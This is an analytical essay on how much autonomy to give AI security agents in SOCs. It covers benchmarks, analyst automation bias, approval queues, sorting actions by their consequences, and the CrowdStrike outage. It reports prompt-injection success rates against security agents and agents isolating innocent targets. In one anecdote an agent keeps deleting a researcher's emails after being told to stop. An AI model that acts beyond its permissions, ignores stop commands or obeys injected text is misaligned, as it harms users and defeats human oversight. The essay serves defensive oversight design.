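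Other tests cover the work after triage, when an agent has to reconstruct an attack. In *Before You Hand Over the Wheel*, Jajodia, Sultana and colleagues (2026) had 11 models answer 229 questions about 25 incidents and sort 135 alerts into real and false. They found steady progress over 18 months, with GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 well ahead of older models, especially on the complicated incidents. But they gave each agent the files that held the evidence. In a SOC, finding those files is a good part of the work, and the agents on GPT-4.1 went wrong at that step.

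*ExCyTIn-Bench* (Wu, Velazco and colleagues, 2025) tests how well agents find evidence in security logs. The researchers, several of whom work for Microsoft, staged eight attacks on a fictional company and put its logs, which come from Microsoft security products, into a database of 57 tables. An agent begins with one alert and some context, then queries the database until it can answer a question about a later point in the attack. A correct answer scores 1, and a wrong answer that contains some of the intermediate findings earns partial credit.

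The best model, Claude Opus 4.5, averaged 0.606 over 589 questions. GPT-4o, released about a year and a half earlier, averaged 0.293. Opus 4.5's scores on individual attacks ranged from 0.825 on an email fraud to 0.491 on a long intrusion run by people. That model is now about a year old, and current models probably score higher. The benchmark also doesn't measure wrong containment, because it includes only real attacks and the agent never has to decide whether to act.

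### From a wrong verdict to a wrong action

In *OpenSec*, Barnes (2026) of Arc Intelligence let four models act as agents in 40 simulated incidents each. Every incident starts with a phishing email and proceeds to stolen passwords, movement between machines and data theft. The agent has 15 steps in which it can read logs and emails, isolate machines, block domains and reset accounts while a simulated attacker continues the attack.

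All four models identified the real threat when they acted, but they also tended to act against other targets. The last column of this table is calculated from the rates Barnes reports.

| Model | Incidents in which it took containment action | Incidents with at least one wrong action | Wrong action as a share of incidents in which it acted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 40 of 40 | 33 | 83% |
| DeepSeek 3.2 | 37 of 40 | 26 | 70% |
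| Gemini 3 | 30 of 40 | 23 | 77% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 25 of 40 | 18 | 72% |

Barnes concludes that Sonnet 4.5 shows some restraint and GPT-5.2 shows none, because GPT-5.2 typically acted at the fourth step and Sonnet 4.5 waited until about the eleventh. The difference looks smaller in the last column. Sonnet 4.5 harmed innocent targets in fewer incidents mainly because it acted in fewer. When it did act, it was about as likely as DeepSeek 3.2 to include a wrong target. Depending on the model, agents took between 46% and 62% of containment actions before looking at any trustworthy evidence about the target.

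The agents in Barnes's test were too eager to act, whereas those that Tsegai and colleagues tested dismissed too many alerts. The set-ups may explain much of the difference. Barnes's instructions listed every containment tool with an example of how to use it, and each incident contained a real attack, so an agent that assumed an attack was always partly right. Most of the alerts that Tsegai and colleagues used were harmless, and the agents could only give verdicts. Neither test gives an error rate that a company could use in its own calculations, and the models in both are out of date. The tests do suggest that an agent can be good at finding an attacker and still often act against innocent users.

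### The CrowdStrike update of July 2024

The best-known case of a security product taking down the systems it protected is the CrowdStrike outage of July 2024. A faulty update from CrowdStrike caused the outage, and no AI agent was involved. Kang and colleagues cite it only as an example of security tools causing disruption, not of mistaken containment by an agent.

CrowdStrike's Falcon software runs partly in the kernel, the core of Windows, where one error can crash the whole machine. Customers could delay new versions of the program itself, but small files describing the suspicious behaviour it should look for went to everyone at once, so that protection kept pace with new threats.

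One of these small files went out at 04:09 UTC on July 19. According to CrowdStrike's root-cause analysis, published that August, the file required the program to check a twenty-first input value, but the program supplied only 20. The program read past the end of its list and crashed Windows, in many cases again at every restart. Earlier files of this type had never used the twenty-first value, so the mismatch had gone unnoticed for months. CrowdStrike's automatic checker passed the file because it was also written for 21 values.

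CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. By then it had crashed about 8.5 million Windows machines by Microsoft's estimate, less than 1% of those in use. Machines stuck in a cycle of crashes didn't recover when the file was withdrawn, so technicians often had to start each one in a recovery mode and delete the file by hand. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights. Afterwards CrowdStrike added the missing check to the program, corrected the checker, began releasing these files in stages and let customers choose when to install them.

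People who want agents to act within limits can use this incident to answer Chismon. Approval would probably not have stopped the update, because the approver would have seen a small file that resembled many harmless ones before it and had passed the checker. A staged release would have prevented most of the damage, because crashed machines stop reporting within minutes. If CrowdStrike had first sent the file to 1% of the affected machines and waited, about 85,000 would have crashed instead of 8.5 million.

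Staged release works well for errors that repeat across many machines. The agent that misread a software update, for example, could isolate 20 of the 2,000 laptops and wait for complaints before isolating the rest. But a company may have only one payment server, so the agent can't test the action on a small share first. Some damage also stays hidden for a while. Nobody may miss an isolated backup server until they need a backup. For systems like these, a person who knows what the server does can help more than a staged release can.

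Staging also takes time, which is why CrowdStrike had sent these files to everyone at once. Ransomware could spread through the other 1,980 laptops while the agent watches the first 20. But the outage is also a reason for caution about the argument from speed, because CrowdStrike gave up a safeguard to keep pace with attackers and caused more damage than most attacks do.

### Provoked false positives

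Attackers can also cause false positives on purpose. If a company blocks whatever looks dangerous, anyone who can make a customer or an employee look dangerous can get that person blocked. Even before AI, many systems locked an account after several wrong passwords, as many still do, so a stranger who knows the username can lock out its owner. Agents with more tools can do more harm when somebody misleads them, for example by making hostile traffic seem to come from a business partner.

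The wrong person can get the blame even if an attacker didn't plan it. In *OrgForge-IT* (2026), a test in which ten models looked for disloyal employees in a simulated company, eight wrongly accused an employee who had fallen for a phone scam. The other two, Claude Opus 4.6 and Devstral 2, cleared them. This is a single invented case, but the mistake is natural because a scam victim often leaves the same traces as an accomplice.

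Agents built on language models are also vulnerable to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides text in an email or log entry and the model treats it as an instruction. Security agents can't avoid such text because their job includes reading what attackers wrote. Barnes planted examples in the simulated incidents. Crude commands to ignore previous instructions rarely worked, but text that fitted the situation succeeded in 15 to 25% of cases, depending on the model. An attempt counted as a success if the agent used a planted name, such as a machine's, in any command, whether a block or only a log search. The share of agents that blocked the wrong thing because of the text may therefore be lower.

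A reviewer might not notice that someone provoked a false positive, because the evidence is often genuine. The failed logins really happened, and the hostile traffic really arrived. Provoked cases are also likely to be rare, and people get worse at spotting rare things. *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* (2023) cites earlier research in which people's ability to pick out malicious emails fell as those emails became a smaller share of the total.

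The same paper cites a simulation by Ben-Asher and Gonzalez in which knowing the particular network improved people's decisions about alerts more than general expertise did. Such knowledge gives a reviewer the best chance of stopping a harmful lockout. An analyst who doesn't realize that the failed logins are a ruse may still know that the 40 accounts the agent proposes to lock belong to the payroll team and that tomorrow is payday, and can refuse to lock them for that reason.

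## What human approval catches in practice

The cost comparison for the payment server used an invented figure of 80% for the share of the agent's wrong actions that a reviewer stops. Much of the case for approval depends on that figure. Approval works when the reviewer has the evidence behind a proposed action and time to study it, can judge the action independently of the agent, and can stop it.

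Suppose an analyst gets a page at 3 a.m. asking whether to isolate the payment server. If the page has only yes and no buttons, the analyst can stop the action but has no evidence to base the decision on. Attaching 40 screens of logs would supply evidence, but the analyst wouldn't have time to read them while the attack spreads. Ghanem adds that reviewers should be able to do the task without the agent and shouldn't belong to the team that runs it. In Ghanem's view, operators who can't meet these conditions shouldn't count as oversight.

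The power to stop an agent's action isn't guaranteed. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, describes a safety researcher who told an agent to confirm before acting. The agent began deleting messages from the researcher's inbox anyway, and carried on when told to stop. A SOC that keeps its approval rule only in the agent's instructions has the same weakness, because the agent can ignore them.

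### How analysts respond to an agent's verdict

The most direct evidence on independent judgement is a randomised trial with 167 professional security analysts. In *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, Bono (2025) had each analyst sort 25 emails that Microsoft employees had reported as suspicious. One group saw a Microsoft AI agent's verdicts and explanations, and another worked without AI. The agent had made no mistakes on these emails, so Bono added some by reversing verdicts and attaching plausible explanations. Bono works for Microsoft, which sells the agent.

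| Agent's verdict | Same answer from analysts who saw it | Same answer from analysts without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious, correct | 88% | 82% |
| Malicious, planted error | 54% | 48% |
| Harmless, correct | 86% | 65% |
| Harmless, planted error | 46% | 17% |

The agent misled analysts most when it called a malicious email harmless. They missed 46% of these emails, compared with 17% for analysts without AI. Bono concludes that analysts needn't look at emails the agent has cleared, since they mostly agree with it. But the figures also support having analysts check some of those emails without seeing the agent's verdict. That would take time, because the analysts without AI also judged 35% of the correctly cleared emails to be malicious.

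Approving containment is more like reviewing a malicious verdict, because the agent is proposing to act. Bono found that the AI had no significant effect on how analysts judged emails it called malicious, and concludes that they don't rubber-stamp such verdicts. They still accepted 54% of the wrong ones, mostly because people working without AI also mistook those harmless emails for malicious ones. A reviewer who stopped the other 46% of wrong containments would lower the payment server's break-even from 80% to about 70%. The trial's pay scheme may have made analysts too suspicious, though, because it awarded four points for correctly identifying a malicious email and one for a harmless email. Someone who would have to explain a stopped payment server might be more reluctant to call something malicious.

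Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without checking it enough. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found it and four that didn't. The evidence was much weaker where experts worked in their own field, and several of the other studies used paid online workers with nothing at stake. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), West Point cadets followed wrong AI advice less often than the public did. So experiments on laypeople probably overstate the problem for a SOC. But Bono's participants were professionals doing familiar work, and wrong all-clears still misled them.

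The way an agent words its verdict also affects whether people accept it. Tariq, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Expertise Gaps*, gave 58 non-experts an AI assistant for spotting phishing emails or network intrusions. People accepted its answers more readily when it sounded confident, whether or not it was right.

A SOC can't measure an agent's accuracy by how often analysts agree with it, because the agent's reasoning can influence their judgment. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* acknowledges that its AI companion's reasoning influenced the analysts, so they couldn't judge it independently. The 25 SOC workers interviewed for *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026) said they worried less about false positives than before and more about missing attacks by relying on AI.

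### Judging before seeing the recommendation

Ghanem proposes that reviewers record their own view before the agent's recommendation appears, so that they are less likely to repeat its mistakes. If the agent and the reviewer each get 10% of cases wrong and their mistakes are unrelated, both will be wrong in only 1% of cases, compared with 10% if the reviewer simply adopts the agent's view.

For the payment server, the analyst would first see the logs and write down whether the machine looks compromised and what to do about it. The agent's proposal would appear only after that, and if it differed from the analyst's answer, the case would need a second look.

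Experiments give this idea partial support. *AI Watchdog* (2026) reviews research on designs that interrupt automatic acceptance, for example by making people commit to an answer first. In one-off decisions, these designs reduced automation bias more reliably than explanations did. But three of them failed in an experiment where 373 people judged the risk of violence by psychiatric patients.

*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) shows that recording a first judgement doesn't fully protect experts from an AI's mistakes. Pathology experts made an estimate from tissue images, then saw an AI's estimate and could revise their own. Across 560 assessments, they moved to the AI's side of a clinical threshold 67 times. They corrected a wrong answer in 29 of those cases and abandoned a right one in the other 38. Those 38 are about 7% of all assessments, but they could only happen when the AI was wrong, so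 the share among its wrong answers must be higher. Time pressure didn't make these reversals more frequent, but it made the resulting errors larger.

Nobody has yet tested Ghanem's version on security agents, and Ghanem lists it as a hypothesis. Also, if the agent contacts an analyst only when it proposes containment, even a neutral question about the payment server reveals that the agent recommends it. The SOC could mix in questions about servers that the agent has classified as healthy, but analysts would then have more cases to review.

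### Fifty hours of review a day

Suppose an agent proposes 600 actions a day and a reviewer needs five minutes for each. Reviewing them all would take 50 hours, or more than six eight-hour shifts with no breaks or other work. A reviewer who had to clear all 600 in one shift would have 48 seconds for each.

The backlog becomes a problem even sooner. If the requests arrive evenly around the clock, 25 come in every hour, but a lone analyst can handle only 12. By the end of an eight-hour shift, 104 requests are waiting, which is almost nine hours of work.

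SOCs had this problem before they had agents. Analysts describe alert fatigue, the loss of attention that comes from checking too many false alarms. *Cry Wolf* (2020) cites research in which frequent false alarms made people perform worse, as the rarity of real attacks also does. An agent can relieve analysts of most alerts, but if it asks permission for everything it does, they have to review a queue of requests instead.

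The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed suggestions labelled as coming from an AI. They corrected fewer of the wrong suggestions when a correction took extra work. On many approval screens, approving a request takes one click, while rejecting it responsibly means investigating it and explaining the decision. A SOC could make the effort more equal by asking for a short reason for either decision, although that would lengthen the queue.

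Better evidence can shorten review time. *ContextBuddy* (2025) tested an assistant that suggests which background information to look at when checking an alert. With it, non-experts classified alerts 21.1% more accurately and took 24% less time, though a few made worse decisions after accepting a suggestion. The same reduction would cut the 50 hours of review to 38, which is still far more than most teams can spare.

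### Approval requests in Claude Code

The largest body of data on approvals comes from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which can ask its user for permission before it runs a command. Users approve 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). An earlier Anthropic post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the figure at 93%. These rates don't prove that users are careless, because a perfect reviewer would also approve 97% of requests if 97% were harmless.

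To find out what users miss, Anthropic had a research vendor hire 1,053 testers for a coding study and swap one approval request in each session for a clearly dangerous command. The testers stopped 13.6% of these commands. The rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. People who click quickly reach 50 requests sooner, so part of that drop may reflect differences between testers rather than fatigue.

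Anthropic published these results to promote its own alternative, an automated reviewer that blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers also worked in a practice environment with nothing of their own to lose, so real users may take more care. Still, the testers caught only 6 (5%) of the 116 dangerous commands that the automated reviewer let through, so having them check the commands it allowed would have helped very little.

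Developers describe their own habits more favourably. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 107 others about permission requests. Of those surveyed, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim, and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that clicking something every ten seconds defeats the purpose of a fast tool. But 76.6% of survey respondents said they look harder at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges.

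As users gain experience, they also move from approving each step to watching and interrupting when needed. In an Anthropic study from early 2026, new users let Claude Code run without approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. The share of work steps that users interrupted also rose with experience, from about 5% to 9%. Anthropic cautions in the study, *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, that manual approval was then the default, so part of the change may be users adjusting the setting to their preference. The figures also don't show whether the interruptions came in time to prevent harm.

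Some differences between coding and security work make review harder for developers, and others make it harder for SOC analysts. Developers answer requests in the middle of another job, but they know what they asked for and can usually return to a saved version of the project. SOC analysts review actions on other people's machines, using evidence an attacker may have shaped, but reviewing is their job. The percentages from coding don't apply to security work, but the habit of clicking through probably does, because it comes from seeing many similar requests that are nearly all fine.

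### What weak review does to the cost comparison

Suppose the payment server's reviewer stops only 10% of wrong actions, slightly fewer than Anthropic's testers did. With the other figures unchanged, the break-even chance of a real attack falls from 80% to one third. If the chance of a real attack is 40%, then under the formula the agent should now isolate the server at once, whereas with the better reviewer it should ask first.

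The agent looks better only because the company is comparing it with a reviewer who adds delay and prevents almost nothing. If the company counts the outage even when the attack is real, acting at once costs $1 million at that 40% chance, while asking the weak reviewer costs $1.02 million on average and asking the good one costs $600,000. Forbidding the agent to isolate the server costs 40% of the damage an uncontained attack would do, which is less than the cost of either acting at once or weak review if that damage is below $2.5 million. An analyst can still decide to isolate the server.

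People who argue against approval because it becomes rubber-stamping often overlook this option. Steve Tidwell, a threat-management director in the aerospace and defence industry, writes in Security Management's *The Authority Gap* that people can't audit reasoning at machine speed and should instead audit the rules that govern agents. People may indeed be unable to audit the reasoning of an agent that makes thousands of decisions an hour. That gives a company a reason to stop relying on approval, but no reason to trust the agent with the payment server. Even Anthropic advises users to review Claude's actions themselves in high-stakes work on live systems.

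### The case for approving actions

The best evidence that approval can work comes from Yan's experiment, in which 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as permanently deleting an old work timesheet. Each request described the action in plain language. The 34 people who had to approve or block every action blocked 59.6% of these seven and allowed 94.1% of the actions the task needed. Nearly all of them approved a call to the airport to confirm a flight, which was one of the seven but which few people would consider harmful. They blocked about two thirds of the other six.

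That is more than four times the share that Anthropic's testers caught. Yan's participants faced 18 requests instead of dozens, read sentences instead of commands, and met overreach often enough to stay alert. The experiment can't separate these causes, but a SOC could partly arrange all of them by asking rarely and explaining each request well.

Yan's results give reason to doubt that rules can replace approval. Another 35 participants set a standing rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, and they blocked about 20 percentage points less overreach than participants who reviewed every action. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved two thirds of the overreaching requests they received. They saw only about 11 requests each, so a shorter queue didn't by itself make them stricter. These were lay people writing a single rule for all spending or all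 deletion, and specialists could write narrower ones. But people in a SOC may also prefer to put off decisions until a request arrives.

Anthropic's data also suggest that people engage with decisions that seem worth making. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents, compared with 3% of its requests for single actions. Users must reject some of those plans because of taste rather than errors, but a plan covers many steps and explains their purpose, which gives a reviewer something to disagree with.

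Approval sometimes stops a harmful action. One developer told Salerno and colleagues about an agent that asked to delete the computer's C drive, where Windows normally keeps the operating system, and the developer asked why. This is one person's recollection, with no log to check it against. Anthropic has also collected 52 real cases of its coding agent overreaching. Some were collected because an employee refused the action, but Anthropic doesn't say how many. Comparable cases from SOCs are harder to find, partly because a refused action leaves no outage for anyone to investigate.

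People who approve actions also learn the system. An analyst who has thought through 20 requests to isolate servers knows which servers the warehouse depends on, and will write better rules for the agent. Tariq and colleagues found that people did better on their own after working with the AI, but these were non-experts who discussed a few cases with an assistant, not analysts approving actions. Ghanem points to the opposite effect, known since the 1980s, in which more reliable automation gives people less practice for the rare occasions when they must take over. Clicking through 600 requests teaches little, which is another reason to ask people to approve a few well-explained ones instead.

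Even careful reviewers reject some correct actions, which the cost formula left out. *Toward Responsible AI-Augmented Cyber Defense* (2026) models a SOC in which analysts review either a small share of alerts or all of them. Full review cuts the false-alarm probability from 12.6% to 0.7%, but it also lowers detection of real attacks from 97.1% to 88.5%. The drop in detection follows from an assumption that analysts recognise 90% of real attacks. Bono's analysts came close to that rate, rejecting 12% of the agent's correct malicious verdicts. The model is more generous about false alarms, with its analysts letting through only about one in 20.

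### Testing whether approval works

A company can measure how good its reviewers are by occasionally planting a request for an action that would be wrong, as Bono and Anthropic did. Approving a planted request must not trigger a real action, so Anthropic changed only the text on the screen in its study. Some of the tests should arrive at 3 a.m. and late in a busy shift, when attention is likely to be lowest. *SAIBERSOC* (2020) applies the same idea to a whole SOC by injecting synthetic attacks and checking how accurately analysts report them.

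Twenty planted errors are enough to estimate roughly what share of errors reviewers catch. If they catch 16, the true rate is probably between about 58% and 92%. The break-even for the payment server is then between 74% and 82%, which is precise enough to distinguish this team from one that catches only 10% of errors.

Planted errors can make reviewers look more accurate than they are if those errors are easier to spot than the agent's own mistakes. Ghanem suggests dividing the share of the agent's real mistakes that reviewers miss by the share of independently planted errors they miss. If they miss 40% of the real mistakes and 10% of the planted errors, the ratio is 4, and the reviewers share many of the agent's blind spots. The SOC learns about the real mistakes only by investigating a sample of approved actions afterwards.

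Override drills test whether an analyst can stop an agent's action. Someone has the agent isolate a test server without warning the analyst on call, who then has to halt the agent and reconnect the server. The SOC records how long this takes and whether the server works afterward. Analysts can also discover in a drill, before a real outage, that they lack the right password.

Response times and refusals are very easy to record. A SOC can compare the usual review time with the time available before an attack does serious damage, and look into approvals that came faster than anyone could have opened the evidence. It can also compare the refusal rate with the agent's known error rate. If 5% of an agent's proposals are wrong, a team that approved all 600 of them let through about 30 mistakes.

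## Sorting actions by their consequences

The most common compromise between approval and autonomy is to have the agent ask about the actions that could do the most damage and take the rest on its own. If the agent that proposes 600 actions a day has to ask about only 30, reviewing them at five minutes each takes two and a half hours instead of 50, and an analyst has time to read the evidence.

The compromise fits the earlier comparison of the laptop and the payment server, which differed only in how much damage a wrong action would do. But someone has to estimate that damage in advance for many actions and systems.

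### The NCSC's five factors

Woollacott (2026), in *NCSC talks up agents for cyber defense*, quotes Chismon's advice that defenders should be "explicitly considering the constraints" instead of copying how attackers use agents. Security teams already do this when they test applications for weaknesses. They usually test an application before it goes live and hand any flaws to its developers, so the testing puts little of the business at risk. According to the consultant Heaton (2026), in *Why AI defence will not cancel out AI attackers*, the NCSC suggests starting with agent tools that advise a person, cover a limited set of systems and are easy to undo.

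To judge other actions, the NCSC offers the five factors that Chismon's argument relied on. They are easiest to apply as questions:

- Reach: how many machines, accounts or people does the action affect?
- Impact: what does it do to each of them?
- Criticality: how much does the organisation depend on them?
- Predictability: how well can anyone foresee the effects?
- Reversibility: can someone undo the effects, and how soon?

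Impact and criticality are easy to confuse. Isolating a laptop has the same impact as isolating the payment server, because either one loses its network connection, but the server is more critical because the company can spare the laptop more easily.

The table applies the questions to six actions at an ordinary office-based company. The ratings are illustrative, and a hospital or a bank would fill in some cells differently.

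| Action | Reach | Impact | Criticality | Predictability | Reversibility | Sensible default |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising a threat report | A few analysts | Changes no system, but may mislead | Low | High | Easy to correct, unless someone has acted on it | Act alone |
| Blocking a web address | Everyone on the network | One site stops working | Usually low; high for a key supplier | Medium, since several services may share an address | Seconds, once someone complains | Act alone, except for listed suppliers |
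| Isolating one laptop | One person | Stops most of that person's work | Usually low | High | Minutes, but the lost hours stay lost | Act alone |
| Ending an executive's session | One person | Forces a new login | Depends on the moment | Low, since the agent rarely knows what the executive is doing | A minute, unless a deadline passes | Act alone, except at protected times |
| Isolating the server that manages everyone's logins | Everyone | New logins fail | Very high | Low | Minutes in principle, but the isolation may lock out the people who would reverse it | Ask |
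| Revoking all credentials | Everyone, and many programs | Every password and key stops working | Very high | Very low, since few companies know every program that uses a key | Days of issuing new ones | Ask, and have a recovery plan ready |

A company can't decide by adding up the scores in the row, because reach, impact and criticality multiply to give the size of the damage. Blocking a web address, for example, reaches everyone but does little harm, because the impact on each person is small. Reversibility determines how long the damage lasts, and predictability determines how far the company can trust the estimate. Together, the five factors give an estimate of F, the cost of a wrong action in the cost formula.

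They don't estimate L, the harm caused by waiting. This gap matters because the actions that most need approval are often the most urgent. An intruder who controls the login server, for example, can create accounts and reset passwords at will, so an hour's delay may do more harm there than anywhere else on the network.

### Reversibility in exact terms

Almost any containment action looks reversible if the test is whether someone can restore the setting. What matters is whether they can undo the effects, and that depends heavily on how soon anyone notices the mistake. The cost of a wrong action is roughly

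F = h(n + u) + k

where h is the damage per hour, n the time until someone notices, u the time needed to undo the action, and k the harm that remains however quickly they undo it.

Suppose an outage of the payment server costs $250,000 an hour. If it takes three and a half hours to notice a mistaken isolation and half an hour to reverse it, the mistake costs $1 million, the figure used earlier. If a monitor reports failed payments within three minutes and an engineer reconnects the server in another three, the mistake costs $25,000. The break-even chance of a real attack then falls from 80% to about 9%, so at the 20% chance used earlier, the agent should isolate the server at once instead of asking. Quick reversal doesn't shorten the outage when the attack is real, because the server has to stay offline until it is clean.

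An action is reversible within a stated time if people can notice and undo it in that time and the remaining harm stays below a limit the company has chosen. By this definition, isolating a backup server may be less reversible than isolating a payment server, because the mistake can go unnoticed for months.

### What the Five Eyes agencies ask for

Six security agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US, including the NCSC, endorse this kind of sorting in the Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026). They wrote it for organisations that build or run any kind of AI agent, so it applies to security agents but is not specific to them.

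The agencies recommend that agents get human approval before taking any high-impact action. They want approval or review wherever an error would have serious consequences, such as when an agent resets a system, sends traffic out of the network or deletes critical records. A request to delete logs should wait until a person has reviewed and approved it.

The agencies say that the system's designers or operators should decide when an agent must ask for approval, and shouldn't delegate that decision to the agent. They should classify actions by potential impact, likelihood and reversibility. But the agencies set no threshold for "high impact", and "designers or operators" could mean the company that sells the agent or the one that uses it. For containment, the company that uses the agent should decide, because a seller may know that isolating a server is disruptive but not know which server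 handles payments.

If a company requires an agent to ask before isolating a critical server, but lets the agent decide which servers are critical, then the agent still chooses when to ask. The company can avoid this by keeping a list of critical servers that the agent can read but not edit.

The agencies also write that organisations should use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. Taken literally, this is hard to reconcile with the approval rule, because an agent limited to such tasks would have no high-impact actions to propose. They probably mean it as a starting point, since they also recommend increasing access and autonomy in stages and reducing them after failures. They suggest that several agents should agree on actions with moderate stakes, and that a person should also approve those with high stakes. Agreement between agents protects less if they all run on the same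 model and make the same mistakes.

The agencies recommend that an agent stop and escalate when it is uncertain, which suits security agents badly. Stopping is safe for an agent that pays invoices, but a security agent that stops at 2 a.m. while files are being renamed may leave ransomware running. A company has to decide what its security agent should do while it waits for an answer, such as suspend the suspicious process.

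In August the NCSC added interim advice after several incidents in which AI models took unsanctioned or unintended actions, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*. Digit.fyi reports that a central recommendation is to determine first how much autonomy an agent needs. That question comes before sorting actions because the answer can leave fewer of them to sort. For example, an agent that only summarises threat reports doesn't need the power to isolate anything, so nobody has to decide when it may do so.

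### A written record of the decisions

Sorting produces dozens of decisions, and a year later few people will remember why they made them. Lenny Zeltser's Security Autonomy Matrix is a table for recording these decisions. It has a row for each workflow in which an AI's mistakes would be damaging or hard to reverse, including workflows where a person still approves every action.

Within a row, the company sets a separate level of autonomy for each kind of action: reading, writing, sending, spending and deleting. The levels run from L0 to L4 and resemble Ghanem's. This sample row, which uses invented values, covers the isolation of computers:

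| Column | Entry |
|---|---|
| Workflow | Isolating computers after a detection |
| Autonomy | The agent reads data independently (L4) and isolates computers with approval (L2) |
| Accountable person | The SOC manager, with an on-call incident lead after hours |
| Gate | An analyst approves each isolation; the incident lead approves any server, or more than five workstations |
| Remaining risk and safeguard | The agent could isolate a machine the business depends on, so every isolation pages the on-call lead, and the help desk can release the machine in minutes |
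| What reopens the decision | Two false isolations in a quarter keep the agent at L2 or return it there; a quarter of accurate ones may justify L3, for high-confidence detections and up to five workstations per incident |

Each row also has an expiry date. If the accountable person hasn't renewed it by then, the agent needs approval for everything it used to do alone. Only that person can grant more autonomy, and a significant change of model should reopen the decision, because it was based on how the agent performed with the old model.

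Zeltser classes an action as a write rather than a delete if the AI can reverse every change in the same system without using a saved copy. Isolating a computer is a write because the agent can reconnect it. Killing a process is a delete because it erases the contents of the process's memory, which may have been the only evidence of what an intruder did. Isolating a computer in an operating theatre is also a write, even though it could harm a patient. The test covers only the state of the machine, so the company has to account for the danger to the patient in the columns for the gate and the remaining risk.

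The rule for promoting an agent to L3 needs to set a minimum number of actions as well as a period. If the agent isolates 20 laptops in a quarter without a mistake, its true error rate could still be as high as about 14%. That may be good enough for laptops, but a company that isolates two servers a year will never collect a useful record on servers. While an analyst approves each isolation, the record also reflects the analyst's judgement, so the company should count the wrong proposals that the analyst rejected, which the agent would have carried out if it were acting alone.

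Zeltser reports no trial of the matrix, so its value depends on the reasoning behind it. Recording a decision in a row doesn't make it a good one, and some actions are hard to assign to any row.

### The surgery and the deal

A hospital's security agent isolates a workstation that looks like 3,000 others. A surgeon was using it to view scans during an operation. The help desk reconnects it within five minutes, but by then the surgeon has had to continue without the scans or stop. In the formula, h(n + u) is very small and k is very large.

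The hospital can handle this case by having whoever is responsible for each system state how long an interruption it can tolerate. If people can't notice and undo a mistaken isolation within that time, the hospital treats isolating that system as irreversible. Because the hospital knows which workstations are in its operating theatres, it can list them and require a call to the theatre before anyone isolates one.

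Deals are harder because an executive's session may matter only on the afternoon of a signing, and the company may be keeping the deal secret from its own SOC. The company could let executives reserve a protected period, without giving a reason, when the agent would have to phone a named person before ending the session.

Every exception also gives an intruder more time on the protected machine, and executives' accounts are attractive targets. Protection should therefore last hours instead of applying permanently to anyone senior, and someone should be ready to answer the agent's call. Even then the list will miss cases, such as the laptop a surgeon borrowed because the usual workstation was broken, so sorting can reduce this kind of mistake but can't eliminate it.

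### Two hundred harmless isolations

A call centre has 240 laptops and needs at least 41 to keep its phone lines open. The agent isolates the laptops one at a time. Each mistaken isolation costs $500, far too little to justify asking a person for approval. The 200th isolation leaves 40 working laptops, and the lines close. Nobody approved the closure, because the agent judged each isolation separately and none looked large enough to need approval.

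The mistake is sorting each action separately. Before isolating another laptop, the agent should compare the total harm from all its actions already in force with the total after one more. The first isolation adds $500, while the two-hundredth adds the cost of closing the call centre.

Few companies can calculate this for every combination of machines, but a simple limit gets most of the benefit. The agent might isolate up to 20 laptops in the call centre without approval and need approval for any more. The limit has to count every isolation still in force. Zeltser's sample limit of five workstations per incident wouldn't be enough, because an agent that treated its alerts as 40 separate incidents could still isolate 200. If the company runs several agents, they need to share one count.

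If an agent can isolate only 20 machines without approval, attackers can use up that limit by provoking false positives on 20 unimportant laptops, then encrypt the rest. The agent should therefore page a person as soon as it reaches the limit. That person should be able to raise the limit for the whole incident, because approving another 180 isolations one by one would recreate the approval queue that sorting actions was meant to remove.

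Actions that are reversible on their own can also become irreversible in combination. For example, an agent might lock the account of the only administrator on shift and then isolate a server that only this administrator can reconnect. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners warn that agents may chain actions in unexpected sequences that turn minor errors into major problems. No company can list every such sequence, but it can deny the agent access to the accounts and tools needed to undo mistakes.

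### Safe on Tuesday, dangerous during a migration

A company's spare payment server is idle on Tuesday, so isolating it would disrupt nothing. On Saturday engineers move all payments to it while they replace the main server. Isolating it would now stop sales, but the company's table still lists it as a spare.

The Five Eyes agencies describe a related fault, in which a system checks permissions only at start-up and an attacker later exploits the outdated answer. They recommend checking each request as it arrives. On Saturday, though, a new check against the same table would give the same wrong answer. An expiry date doesn't help much, because a row renewed every six months won't reflect a migration that lasts a weekend. Some organisations couldn't rewrite their tables that quickly anyway. Some British government bodies, for example, need weeks to change a detection rule.

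The permission should include the condition from the start. The agent may isolate the spare server unless the change calendar lists work on that server or the server has handled a payment in the last ten minutes. The payment check covers emergency changes and migrations that overrun, which people often don't enter in a calendar. If the calendar shows no work but payments are arriving, the agent should ask a person before isolating the server.

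This works for changes that leave a trace the agent can read, but not if an engineer plans to switch payments to the spare server in five minutes and has only told a colleague in person.

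## Checking the result instead of approving the step

Approval matters less when a machine can test an agent's work before anyone depends on it. An agent can repair a copy of a program and, if the repair fails, throw the copy away and try again. The failure uses some computing time but disrupts nobody. Software repair is therefore the clearest case for letting agents work without asking for approval at each step.

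### From a flaw to a release

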